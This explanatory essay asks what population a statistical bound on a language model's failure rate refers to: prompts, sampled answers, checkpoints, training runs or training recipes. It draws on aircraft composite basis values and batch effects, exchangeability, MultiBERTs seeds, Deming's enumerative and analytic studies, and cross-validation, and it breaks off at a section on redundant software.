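# What counts as the population when computing statistical bounds on trained model behavior

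## Statistical bounds and the random steps in making a language model

AI developers use statistical bounds to make claims about untested behavior from a limited number of tests. Suppose a developer gives a language model 1,000 prompts (the texts a user sends to it), grades each answer as acceptable or a failure, and finds no failures. The developer then reports, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If the true failure rate were p and the results were independent, the chance of 1,000 acceptable answers in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p reaches about 0.3%. At any higher rate, the developer would see at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

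The arithmetic does not determine which failure rate p is. It might be this model's rate on prompts like the 1,000 tested, its rate on whatever users send next month, or the failure rate of the next model the developer trains in the same way. The 0.3% figure could be applied to any of these, but the test supports some of these uses much better than others.

The same question arises with published tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests them for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, an average of nine pairs per topic. The requests in each pair are for the same thing but from opposite political perspectives. Whether a bound computed from the results should use a sample size of 1,350 or 150 depends on whether the claim is about those 150 topics or political topics in general.

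Aircraft engineers have had to answer a similar question for decades, because they design with strength figures for material that has not yet been made. Their definitions are a good place to start.

### Averages, percentiles and confidence

A population is the set of all cases that a statistical claim is about, and a sample is the part of it that somebody measured. The US Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2002), a guide to testing the fiber-reinforced materials used in aircraft, gives the example of all possible tensile strength measurements for one composite material at room temperature and 95% relative humidity. The members of this population are measurements, and the humidity and temperature are part of its definition, so measurements at a different humidity belong to a different population. Most members of the original population do not exist, because nobody will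 ever break most of the test pieces (specimens) that the material could supply.

Ten percent of a population lies below its tenth percentile. In the handbook's worked example, strength follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1000 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress) and a standard deviation of 125 MPa. The tenth percentile of a normal distribution is 1.282 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 1000 − 1.282 × 125, or about 840 MPa. An engineer who knew the whole population could design with that number and expect nine specimens in ten to exceed it.

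Engineers never know the whole population. They have perhaps ten specimens, whose average and spread differ somewhat from the true ones, so they choose a figure low enough to be safe in most samples, called an allowable. A B-basis value is a strength that lies below the population's tenth percentile with 95% confidence. An A-basis value lies below the first percentile with the same confidence, so 99% of the population should exceed it. The 95% confidence describes the procedure. If many engineers each drew ten specimens from the same population and calculated a B-basis value, 95% of their values would fall below the true tenth percentile. About one engineer in twenty would get a value that is too high, and could not tell from the ten specimens.

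For a normal population, the B-basis value is the sample mean minus k times the sample standard deviation. The factor k depends on the number of specimens. For ten specimens it is 2.355, compared with 1.282 if the engineer knew the population. The formula for a confidence bound on the mean first divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. The table applies both formulas, with factors from the Department of Defense handbook, to samples with a mean of 1000 MPa and a standard deviation of 125 MPa.

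| Specimens tested | Lower 95% bound on the mean (MPa) | B-basis value (MPa) | A-basis value (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 928 | 706 | 502 |
| 30 | 961 | 778 | 617 |
| Unlimited | 1000 | 840 | 709 |

All three columns rise with more testing, but toward different limits. Testing reduces the engineer's uncertainty about the population but not the population's spread, and a basis value has to allow for both. The bound on the mean allows only for the uncertainty, so if an engineer used 961 MPa as a safe design strength, about 38 specimens in 100 would break below it.

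Statisticians call a basis value a tolerance bound. MathWorld's *Tolerance Interval*, an entry in an online mathematics encyclopedia, defines the general case with two probabilities, and for a B-basis value L the definition reduces to

P[share of the population above L ≥ 0.90] ≥ 0.95.

The inner figure, 0.90, refers to members of the population, while the outer figure, 0.95, refers to the random selection of the sample. When the sample is small, that selection can change the result considerably. In an example from the handbook's chapter *Statistical Methods*, five specimens of a composite broke at 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 thousand pounds per square inch, which gives a B-basis value of 195. Another five specimens from the same population could easily have given 180 or 220.

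Engineers can also compute these values without assuming a bell curve. If 90% of a population lies above some value, the chance that 29 random specimens all lie above it is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. The lowest of 29 results is therefore a B-basis value whatever the shape of the population. With 28 specimens the chance is 5.2%, which is above the 5% allowed. By the same reasoning, an A-basis value needs 299 specimens. The calculation is the same as the one for the 1,000 prompts, with "breaks above the value" in place of "acceptable answer."

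When each case is a single pass or fail, a bound on the average is equivalent to a bound on a share of the population. For example, a failure rate below 0.3% means that more than 99.7% of results are acceptable. The two bounds differ when each case has its own failure rate. Suppose that nine of ten models never fail and the tenth fails on 3% of prompts. The average failure rate is 0.3%, but anyone using the tenth model faces ten times that rate. So anyone making a claim about models, or about prompts that the model may answer well on one attempt and badly on the next, has to say whether it bounds an average or a percentile.

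### Which untested cases a sample can stand for

A bound is useful because it applies to cases outside the sample. In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) treat statistical inference as entirely a matter of using data on some units to make a statement about another unit. They complain that standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to ignore its connection with the new unit. They propose exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, as that connection.

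Cases are exchangeable when their order and identity carry no information, meaning that permuting the labels 1 to n does not change the joint probability of the results X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. A further case is exchangeable with the sample if all n + 1 cases together meet the same condition. In *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference*, Rougier (2015) describes exchangeability as believing the same things about every subset of the cases of a given size. Rougier adds that treating a population as exchangeable means choosing to ignore everything about it except the values in the sample.

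Exchangeability does not require independence. If the failure rate is unknown, each failure you see raises the probability you assign to another, so your beliefs about the results are linked. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) presents de Finetti's theorem, which shows that the results in any infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and failures behave like independent draws with a common but uncertain failure rate, equal to the long-run frequency of failures. The theorem justifies the opening calculation's assumption that there was a single p to bound.

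The same judgment supports a prediction about the next case. Rougier's rule is to add one to the count of each possible outcome before calculating the proportions. After 1,000 acceptable answers and no failures, the chance that the next answer is a failure is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The rule is a good approximation for someone who, before the test, had no strong view on whether 1,001 passes were more probable than 1,000 passes and one failure. Someone already nearly certain that the model never fails would reject the rule, and Rougier considers this a useful way to discover that one has a strong prior belief. The 0.1% prediction is consistent with the 0.3% bound because the prediction is a best estimate for a single new case, while the bound is a cautious limit on the long-run rate. Both require the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones.

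An example from Lindley and Novick shows how the choice of population can change the conclusion. Of 40 patients who received a treatment, 50% recovered; of 40 who did not, 40% recovered. Yet among both the men and the women, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher for the untreated. The doctor had given the treatment mostly to men, who recovered more often whether treated or not. For a new patient, the treatment looks like a bad idea. The same numbers could instead describe plants, with white and black varieties in place of treated and untreated patients, high yield in place of recovery, and tall and short plants in place of men and women. In that case, the white variety seems the better one to sow. The advice differs because a new patient is comparable only with earlier patients of the same sex, while a new seed is comparable with all earlier seeds of its variety, since nobody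 knows at sowing how tall any seed will grow.

Exchangeability also depends on the quantity being measured. A tester's prompts may be exchangeable with users' prompts in length but not in how often they draw out a harmful answer. *Six Statistical Senses* concedes that tomorrow is never strictly exchangeable with today. People usually mean something weaker, that once they have described the future as well as they can by its known characteristics, the remaining uncertainty resembles the uncertainty in past records. For a language model, the known characteristics include which model it is, who is using it and for what. Judging the 1,001st prompt from the same tester to be exchangeable with the first 1,000 requires only a weak assumption. Extending that judgment to users' prompts requires an argument about how users differ from testers, and extending it to another model requires an argument about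 how models come to differ.

### Where chance and choice enter

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make one, the developer first picks an architecture (the layout of the calculation), gathers and filters text, writes the training code and chooses settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. The data, architecture, code and settings make up the training recipe. Anyone who follows the recipe again repeats these decisions, so they are not random in the relevant sense, though some may be arbitrary.

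A training run executes the recipe once and produces one set of weights. The program first fills the weights with small random numbers, because units that started out identical would receive identical adjustments and never learn to do different things. It then shuffles the training text and works through it in small groups of passages, adjusting the weights after each group, so what the model learns from early passages affects what it learns from later ones. A random number generator determines both the initial weights and the order of the text, starting from a single number called the seed, so using the same seed reproduces both.

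A training run repeated with the same seed may still not end with the same weights. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Large training runs split their sums across many chips, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware and the timing. Since each adjustment to the weights builds on the one before, a difference in the last digit can grow over many steps. The seed therefore fixes the random choices written into the developer's program, but not the variation that hardware can add.

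Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. The program saves the current weights at intervals, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Post-training then teaches the model, in stages, to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It has its own random steps. The order of examples matters again, and so may the particular people who wrote or rated them. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The answers are random draws, so an early lucky draw can affect which answers the model later produces and learns from. A developer can also start several post-training runs from one pretrained checkpoint, and those runs share whatever was peculiar to their pretraining.

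The developer then chooses which checkpoint to release, usually after looking at test scores. This matters for exchangeability, because a checkpoint chosen for its scores is no longer interchangeable with those that were rejected. If the developer picks the best of twenty checkpoints on some test, part of that checkpoint's score on the test is likely to be luck.

The prompt distribution describes how often a model receives each kind of prompt. There are at least two such distributions, one in the test, which the tester controls, and one in use, which nobody fully controls. For each prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. At any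 temperature above zero, the same prompt can get a different answer each time, and this variation is called sampling randomness.

Because of these steps, the population behind a bound could be training runs (with their seeds and hardware), checkpoints, prompts, or repeated answers to one prompt. A single test result can be written as Y(r, c, q, a), where r is the run, c the checkpoint, q the prompt and a the answer. The test of 1,000 prompts used one answer per prompt, all from one checkpoint of one run, so it is a sample of only one training run. The sample standard deviation is undefined for a single case because its formula divides by n − 1, and the Department of Defense table of factors for B-basis values starts at two specimens, with a k of 20.581.

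## How production batches enter a material allowable

An engineer whose specimens all come from one batch has much the same problem as a developer who has tested one training run. The factor of 2.355 for ten specimens assumes ten independent draws from the population, and composite specimens are seldom independent. Many aircraft composites start as prepreg, fiber that a supplier has combined with partly cured resin. A manufacturer stacks layers of prepreg, cures the stack into a flat panel under heat and pressure, and cuts the panel into specimens. Specimens from one batch share their raw materials, so the quality of the batch raises or lowers the strength of all of them.

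A worked example in *Statistical Methods* has 31 tensile strengths from six batches, given without a unit.

| Batch | Specimens | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 339.1 | 8.2 | 328.1 to 347.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 308.7 | 12.4 | 293.5 to 326.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 317.1 | 16.2 | 291.9 to 337.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 313.1 | 12.6 | 297.7 to 327.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 322.0 | 8.6 | 313.0 to 334.6 |
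| 6 | 5 | 297.6 | 9.3 | 288.0 to 309.8 |

Suppose the engineer had tested only batch 1. The factor k for five specimens is 3.407, so the B-basis value would be 339.1 − 3.407 × 8.16, or about 311. That figure is sound for batch 1, but 12 of the 26 specimens from the other batches broke below it, including all five from batch 6. Testing more specimens from batch 1 would make the value even less suitable for the other batches. If the average and spread stayed the same, k would fall toward 1.282 and the B-basis value would rise toward 329, and 24 of the other 26 specimens broke below 329.

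### The batch model and its target

The handbook's model treats each measured strength x as a sum of three parts:

x = μ + b + e

The constant μ is the average over specimens from an endless series of a factory's batches, all tested under the same conditions. The batch effect b is a batch's average minus μ, and it is the same for every specimen in that batch. The remainder e is a specimen's value minus its batch's average. In the model, b and e both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The variance of b is the between-batch variance, σb², and that of e is the within-batch variance, σe².

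If a laboratory tests many specimens from one batch, their average approaches μ + b for that batch. The average approaches μ only as the laboratory tests specimens from more batches.

Under this model, a basis value lies, with 95% confidence, below the chosen percentile of "a randomly chosen observation from a randomly chosen future batch." The population therefore consists of specimens from batches that mostly do not exist yet, and the tested batches are only evidence about it. The population's variance is σb² + σe².

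### Random and fixed effects

Batches are a random effect in the handbook's model, which treats each batch's shift as a random draw from an unlimited population of shifts. Separate basis values for the six batches already tested would be of little use to a designer who will build with next year's material.

The handbook contrasts batches with ply counts. A ply is one layer of the composite, and specimens with different numbers of plies may differ in average strength. If they differ a lot, an engineer can calculate a separate basis value for each ply count, because the designer chooses the number of plies. Treating the tested ply counts as a random sample from a population would make no sense. Ply count is a fixed effect, meaning that the shift in average strength at a given ply count will recur in future specimens with that count.

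Some groupings can be either fixed or random effects. The handbook treats differences between the companies that fabricate a material as a random effect if the companies tested are a small sample of all present and future fabricators. In another example, two manufacturers combine their test results but each wants its own basis value, so the manufacturer is a fixed effect and the batches within each manufacturer are a random effect. The measurements look the same in both situations, so the choice depends on the claim somebody wants to make with them.

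The classification affects how to spend a testing budget. Specimens that share a random shift provide partly redundant information, so the handbook recommends testing more groups rather than taking more measurements in each group.

### Testing whether batches can be pooled

If batches hardly differ, the engineer can ignore them and treat all the specimens as one sample. The handbook decides this with the k-sample Anderson-Darling test, whose starting hypothesis is that all k batches come from identical populations. The engineer sorts all n results together and, at each distinct value, compares each batch's share of results up to that point with the share in the combined data. The test statistic adds up the squared differences:

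ADK = (n − 1) / [n²(k − 1)] × Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ hⱼ(nFᵢⱼ − nᵢHⱼ)² / [Hⱼ(n − Hⱼ) − nhⱼ/4]

Here nᵢ is the number of specimens in batch i, and hⱼ is the number of results equal to the j-th distinct value. Hⱼ is the number of results below that value plus half of those equal to it, and Fᵢⱼ is the same count within batch i. The denominator is smallest at the ends of the sorted data, which gives extra weight to differences among the weakest and strongest specimens.

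For identical populations, ADK averages about 1. The engineer rejects the hypothesis if ADK exceeds a critical value that identical batches would exceed only 5% of the time. The six batches in the table have an ADK of 2.45, above the critical value of 1.56, so the engineer cannot pool them. In another example, with three compressive strengths from each of ten batches, ADK is 1.24 and the critical value is 1.37, so the handbook pools the batches and treats them as 30 independent specimens.

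Passing the test is weak evidence that batches are alike. The handbook also describes an F test, which compares the variation among batch averages with the variation inside batches. For the same ten batches, the ratio is 2.72, above the 5% critical value of 2.39, so the F test rejects the hypothesis of equal averages. Pooling raises the B-basis value only slightly in this case, from about 107 to about 110 with normal-distribution formulas. The risk of pooling batches that differ grows as batches become fewer. *Guidelines for Property Testing of Composites*, a chapter of the same handbook (MIL-HDBK-17-1F), warns that finding no significant variation among a few batches may be deceptive, since further batches might reveal variation that the first few masked.

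A test on few batches is likely to miss moderate differences between them, but it can detect large ones even with three batches. *cmstatr Tutorial* (Kloppenborg, 2020) demonstrates the test on fictional data. One set of 28 specimens from three batches fails with a p-value of 0.0026, and five other sets of 18 or 19 specimens, also from three batches each, pass with p-values above 0.5.

### The basis value when batches differ

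When the batches fail the pooling test, the handbook turns to analysis of variance, a method that separates the variation between groups from the variation inside them. The engineer first calculates two mean squares. With x̄ᵢ and sᵢ for the average and standard deviation of batch i, and x̄ for the average of all n specimens, they are

MSB = Σ nᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² / (k − 1)

MSE = Σ (nᵢ − 1)sᵢ² / (n − k)

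Batches may differ in size, so the method uses an effective batch size, n′ = (n − Σnᵢ²/n) / (k − 1), which equals the ordinary batch size when all batches have the same number of specimens. The remaining steps are

S = √[MSB/n′ + MSE × (n′ − 1)/n′]

u = MSB/MSE, or 1 if that ratio is below 1

w = √[u / (u + n′ − 1)]

T = [k0 − k1/√n′ + (k1 − k0)w] / (1 − 1/√n′)

B = x̄ − T·S

S estimates the standard deviation of the whole population, including future batches. On average, MSE equals σe² and MSB equals σe² + n′σb², so the expression under the square root averages σb² + σe². The tolerance factor T replaces the k of the simpler formula. It combines two ordinary factors from the handbook's tables, k0 for a sample of n specimens and k1 for a sample whose size is the number of batches. Taking both from the A-basis table gives an A-basis value.

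For the six batches, MSB is 983.0, MSE is 134.8 and n′ is 5.16, which gives S = 17.3, u = 7.29 and w = 0.798. The factor is 1.768 for 31 specimens and 3.007 for six, so T is 2.560 and the B-basis value is 316.0 − 2.560 × 17.3, or 272. Pooling the 31 specimens, whose ordinary standard deviation is 16.6, would have given 287. Almost all of the difference between the two values comes from T, since S is only slightly larger than the ordinary standard deviation.

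The formula for T is easiest to understand at its extremes. If batches do not differ, u is 1 and w is 1/√n′. The two terms containing k1 then cancel, leaving k0(1 − 1/√n′) in the numerator, so T equals k0 and every specimen counts in full. If batches differ but specimens within each batch are nearly identical, u grows without limit and w approaches 1. The terms containing k0 then cancel and T approaches k1, as if the engineer had tested one specimen from each batch. The table shows the range between these extremes for six batches and 31 specimens, with the average held at 316 and S at 17.3.

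| Share of variance that lies between batches | u | T | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.77 | 285 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 2.19 | 278 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 2.50 | 273 |
| 55% (the actual data) | 7.3 | 2.56 | 272 |
| 75% | 16.5 | 2.77 | 268 |
| 100% | no limit | 3.01 | 264 |

The total spread is the same in every row. The basis value falls because the specimens carry less independent information about it.

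The method assumes that strengths are normally distributed within each batch, that every batch has the same variance, and that the batch averages are normally distributed. In the handbook's simulations, moderate departures from normality within batches did little harm, while unequal variances usually made the basis value too conservative but sometimes not conservative enough. The handbook has no useful test of whether batch averages are normal with fewer than twenty batches. Engineers usually have far fewer, yet a claim about poor future batches depends on the shape of that distribution.

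### How many batches to test

The handbook gives a rule for planning tests. Suppose that n independent specimens would give a basis value stable enough for the engineer's purpose. If the specimens instead come in batches of J, and ρ is the correlation between two specimens from the same batch, the number required is approximately

ñ = n[(J − 1)ρ + 1]

In the batch model, ρ equals σb²/(σb² + σe²), the share of variance that lies between batches. The rule is based on how ρ affects averages: the average of J specimens from one batch has (J − 1)ρ + 1 times the variance of the average of J independent specimens. When ρ is 0, batches make no difference and ñ equals n. If ρ is 1, all specimens from a batch have the same value, so the engineer needs n batches regardless of J.

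Nobody knows ρ before testing, but according to the handbook, one half is adequate for most planning. The six batches above give an estimate of 0.55. In the handbook's example, the goal is an A-basis value as stable as a B-basis value from five independent specimens, which is a modest goal given how unstable those B-basis values are. An A-basis value needs about three times as many specimens, so n is 15. With three specimens per batch, ñ is 15 × (2 × ½ + 1) = 30, which means ten batches of three.

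By the same rule, extra specimens from one batch add little. Thirty specimens in three batches of ten would be worth 30/5.5, or between five and six independent specimens. An unlimited number from a single batch would be worth only 1/ρ, which is two. The handbook therefore favors spreading a fixed number of specimens over as many batches as possible, though it notes that a new batch costs much more to test than a few more specimens from an old one.

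Two batches are too few for the analysis-of-variance method. In the example with two manufacturers, the second tested three specimens from each of two batches. The six strengths ranged from 81.3 to 94.2 and averaged 88.6, yet the method gives a B-basis value of 34.6, which is safe but useless for design. With two batches, the engineer must estimate how much all future batches will vary from a single difference between averages. The factor k1 for a sample of two is 20.581, which raises T to about 11.5.

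In this situation, the handbook recommends obtaining more batches, or pooling the two if their averages are so close that the difference doesn't matter in practice. If the engineer can do neither, the fallback is to calculate a basis value for each batch and use the lower one for the time being. That value covers material like the weaker batch, but not a third batch that is weaker still.

The two manufacturers could also pool their data to estimate variation. If they assume the same between-batch and within-batch variances but keep separate averages, their five batches together give B-basis values of 59.4 for the first manufacturer and 71.9 for the second, compared with 52.8 and 34.6 when each uses only its own data. The second manufacturer's value more than doubles with no new tests. The improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the two processes are equally variable, which is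 hard to check with only five batches.

MIL-HDBK-17-1F requires at least 30 specimens from at least five batches, for each property and test environment, for any B-basis value it publishes. Each of the first five batches must use its own lots of fiber and resin. Otherwise, a supplier could make five nominal batches from one lot of fiber, and the tests would not measure variation between fiber lots.

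### Batches and panels

The batch model has one level of grouping, but composites usually have at least two, because manufacturers cure specimens together in panels. Small differences in curing can shift the properties of a whole panel, much as a difference in raw material shifts those of a whole batch.

If a laboratory tests one panel from each batch, it cannot separate shifts between batches from shifts between panels. The two are confounded because every change of batch is also a change of panel, so the calculated between-batch variance is the sum of the batch and panel variances. *Statistical Methods* warns that the resulting basis value can be lower than it should be. Whether it is too low depends on the intended use. A future part made from a new batch will also go through a new curing cycle, so if curing varies as much in production as it did for the test panels, the designer needs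 the combined variance. The warning matters more if the panel differences come from how the laboratory made its test pieces.

The opposite error can occur when a laboratory tests each batch at several temperatures and uses a different panel for each temperature. Differences between panels are then counted in the within-batch variance, as if they were independent from specimen to specimen. But specimens from one panel share them, so the basis value may be somewhat too high. According to the handbook, this is the less serious problem, because the calculation still handles batch differences correctly, and specimens often vary considerably within a panel anyway.

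For published values, the handbook requires specimens from at least two panels per batch, cured in separate cycles, which gives engineers some chance to see how much panels from the same batch differ. If two panels from one batch differ about as much as two panels from different batches, the handbook allows extra panels to stand in for extra batches, which is much cheaper. How a technician prepares or grips a specimen during testing can also add variation, and the formulas treat all of it as variation in the material.

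### What the current handbook keeps

The Department of Defense handbook continues as CMH-17, whose 2012 edition kept the batch procedure but changed two thresholds. One of them is the critical value of the Anderson-Darling test, which the new edition sets at the 2.5% level, according to documentation for cmstatr, a software package for analyzing composite test data. The older handbook used 5%. An engineer now needs stronger evidence before treating batches as different, so more data sets will be pooled, which generally produces higher basis values.

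The other change is a more cautious minimum number of batches. The older text gave the method for three or more, but the package's source code, *Calculate k factor for basis values (kB, kA) with normal distribution*, checks for at least five. Both use the same formulas for S, u, w and T.

The current edition is CMH-17's *Composite Materials Handbook Volume 1* (2022). Its summary of changes lists revisions to the statistical chapter's coverage of regression, comparing new data with old, and software, but none to the pooling test or the analysis-of-variance method. Engineers still use both. Castillo (2025), in *Syensqo (Formerly Solvay) EP2190 T650 3K PW Fabric RC 37% Material Allowables*, a report of design values for a woven composite, includes the Anderson-Darling test for batches and analysis-of-variance basis values. The report treats data from one or two batches separately, as "estimates,"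 using a method that adds variance when the data vary suspiciously little.

### When a batch is the right unit

The handbook does not list the conditions that make a batch the right unit for these calculations, but the procedure depends on four.

1. The batches come from a stable process. Otherwise past batches are not exchangeable with future ones. The handbook describes three consecutive batches followed, more than a year later, by five more. It advises against treating them as eight random batches from one population without a justification, even though the two groups' averages, 393 and 383, do not differ significantly. With so few batches, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −14 to 34, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. For the same reason, manufacturers keep testing samples of new material after they have a basis value, and a supplier that alters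 its process has to show that the product is equivalent.

2. A batch shifts all its specimens together. This shared shift is the b in the model. If it is negligible, the batch labels carry no information and the engineer can pool the specimens.

3. Future use will draw new batches. A designer who planned to use only material already in the warehouse could test each batch there and give it its own basis value, which would make batches a fixed effect.

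4. Engineers can test several batches. A single batch provides no estimate of the between-batch variance, and the handbook's software prints a warning that it has assumed this variance to be negligible. Two batches provide an estimate so uncertain that it turned an average strength of 88.6 into a basis value of 34.6.

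## A claim about one model and a claim about its training recipe

Whether a statistical bound should account for differences between training runs depends on whether the claim is about one model or the recipe used to train it. An aircraft designer has to allow for differences between batches because next year's parts will come from new batches. But a language model's developer trains it once and serves copies of the same weights to everyone, so its users may never encounter a second training run.

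### Artifacts and procedures

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call a particular trained model an artifact and its training recipe a procedure. The procedure consists of the architecture, training data, initialization scheme and loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). They focus on research on BERT, a Google language model that appears in thousands of papers. Most published results on such models rest on a few released checkpoints. If a researcher finds that BERT handles some point of grammar badly, the cause may be BERT's design or an accident of the one run that Google released. To help researchers tell these apart, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples.

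"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" defines L(s) as the expected score of the model from seed s over the whole distribution of test inputs. The average of L(s) over all seeds, E[L(S)], describes the training procedure. In the batch model, L(s) corresponds to μ + b, the average of one batch, and E[L(S)] corresponds to μ. A larger test set gives a better estimate of L(s), but an accurate estimate of E[L(S)] also requires more seeds. The paper's resampling method, the Multi-Bootstrap, accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of both test examples and seeds.

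### Three uses of one test result

In the earlier example, a developer's model gave 1,000 acceptable answers to 1,000 prompts. If the developer releases the tested weights, the claim is about L(s) for the one seed that produced them, and the 0.3% bound applies to prompts like those in the test.

Suppose instead that the developer runs the recipe again next month and releases the new model without testing it. The old result is a sample of one run from a population of runs. Call a run good if its failure rate is below 0.3%, and assume the first run was correctly identified as good. Even if only 5% of the recipe's runs were good, a single random run would be good 5% of the time, so one good run shows with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of runs are good. To show with the same confidence that at least 90% are good, the developer would need 29 good runs out of 29, just as an engineer needs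 29 specimens to compute a B-basis value without assuming a bell curve.

People also use evidence from one run to support claims about another existing run, as when a company defends its current model by citing an older model's record. If both runs came from the same recipe, the older one provides some evidence, but each run deviates from the recipe's average, and both deviations add to the error. Suppose that failure rates are around 1% and vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Even with unlimited testing of the first run, predictions about the second would have a standard error of √2 × 0.2, or 0.28 points. Testing the second run directly on about 1,240 prompts would be just as accurate. If the runs came from different recipes, this calculation would also require an assumption about how much the change in recipe affects the failure rate.

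### When training variation drops out

The argument for ignoring training variation in a released model is that its weights no longer change. Copies of the weights are exact, whereas two panels from one batch of prepreg always differ a little, and every answer that a user receives comes from one of these copies. In the notation Y(r, c, q, a), the run r and the checkpoint c have the same values in testing and in use, and only the prompt q and the sampled answer a vary. Other initial weights would have produced another model, but nobody will use it. The run is therefore a fixed effect, like the batches in a warehouse that a designer has already tested and will use up.

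This argument is correct for the claim it covers, provided that the model in use behaves like the one tested. Developers often alter a model after training. They may prune it by removing some of its weights, or quantize it by storing each weight with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), covers such changes in systems that assist people or work alongside them. An applicant must document any optimization that may affect the model's behavior and assess its effect. The applicant must also check that converting the model for its final platform has not damaged the properties established earlier, and examine differences in hardware and software between the original and final platforms, including their mathematical libraries. Examining these differences is unnecessary if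 the applicant verifies the complete model on the platform where it will run.

The argument also no longer applies once the developer replaces the weights, even if the product keeps its name. Nor does it cover prompts unlike the tested ones. Two models trained with the same recipe may have equal test scores but behave quite differently on such prompts, and a recipe that allows this is called underspecified.

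Exact copying also has a drawback. Suppose that one training run in twenty produces a model with a serious flaw that the tests miss, and that 1,000 hospitals use models trained with the same recipe. If each hospital's model came from a separate run, about 50 hospitals would have the flaw, and rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. If all the hospitals used copies of one model, there would be a 95% chance that none had the flaw and a 5% chance that all did. The expected number is 50 in both cases. A weak batch of composite affects only the parts made from it, but a flaw in the weights affects every user. A hospital could not protect itself by consulting a second copy, because that copy would have the same flaw.

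### Deming's two kinds of study

In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, Deming (1975) classifies statistical studies by how their results will be used. An enumerative study leads to action on the material sampled. For example, a buyer might assay samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for that shipload. An analytic study leads to action on the process that produced the material, as when farmers test varieties of wheat to choose what to sow in future. To tell the two apart, Deming imagines a 100% sample. Assaying the entire shipload would settle its value, apart from measurement error, but a complete record of last year's harvest would still leave next year's uncertain.

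By this criterion, a developer who grades a random sample of the million documents that a model has already sorted is doing an enumerative study. A claim about next month's training run is analytic, since even perfect knowledge of today's model would not settle it. Developers most often want to make a claim about a released model in future use, which is a mixture of the two. They have all of the weights but none of the future prompts, so the claim is enumerative with respect to the training run and analytic with respect to the prompts. The fixed-weights argument removes only the doubt about the training run.

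Deming is stricter about analytic problems than the composites handbook. He argues that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in such a problem, because nobody can collect enough data to predict future conditions. He quotes a large airline's letter promising that nine new aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service, and asks how past tests could cover all future conditions. A B-basis value attaches 95% confidence to batches that do not exist yet, which looks like the kind of calculation Deming rules out.

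The two positions are compatible if the 95% is conditional on the process staying as it was. Deming allows conditional formulas, but insists that only knowledge of the subject can justify the condition. In one of Deming's examples, two years of tests on a railway showed little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of iron ore pellets per car. The result was useful because the railway's engineers and accountants were confident that the next year would be similar, which statistical theory could not have established.

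### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a predictive model's error when data are scarce, is a precedent closer to machine learning. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits a model to nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. The analyst then fits a final model to all the data and reports the average error from the ten tests, none of which tested that final model.

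Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, ask which error that average estimates. With X for the inputs in the training data and Y for the outcomes, they distinguish two:

Err_XY = E[error on a new case | X, Y]

Err = E[Err_XY]

Err_XY is the error of the particular trained model, and Err is the average of that error over all training sets of the same size from the same source. Someone about to deploy the model wants Err_XY, while a researcher comparing fitting methods may prefer Err.

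Bates and colleagues prove that, for linear regression fitted by least squares with normally distributed noise of constant variance, cross-validation estimates Err better than it estimates Err_XY, the final model's true error. Given X, the cross-validation result is statistically independent of Err_XY. This is because Err_XY depends only on the fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation result depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted values), and in this setting the residuals are independent of the coefficients. Two analysts with the same inputs but different measured outcomes could therefore exchange cross-validation results and know as much about their own models' true error as before.

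The distinction matters most when the number of coefficients is a substantial fraction of the number of observations. When there are many more observations than coefficients, cross-validation estimates both errors about equally well. The proof does not extend to neural networks. Testing a finished model on fresh cases still estimates that model's own error. The proof gives reason for caution when a developer tests some models and releases another, perhaps after retraining on data held back for the test. For linear models, Bates and colleagues find that refitting after a single split adds too little variance to matter in practice.

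They also warn about false precision. The ten models share most of their training data, so their errors are correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations of 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

Bates and colleagues average over new training data, whereas Sellam and colleagues keep the text fixed and average over seeds. Only the second population matches a training recipe, because a recipe includes its data. If a developer plans to gather fresh text for each run, the runs come from a wider population, and retraining on the old text with different seeds would miss some of that variation.

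### Programs as draws from a specification

In the 1980s, NASA studied a way to make critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system adopts the majority output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined the independence assumption with a model that treats each version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to one specification.

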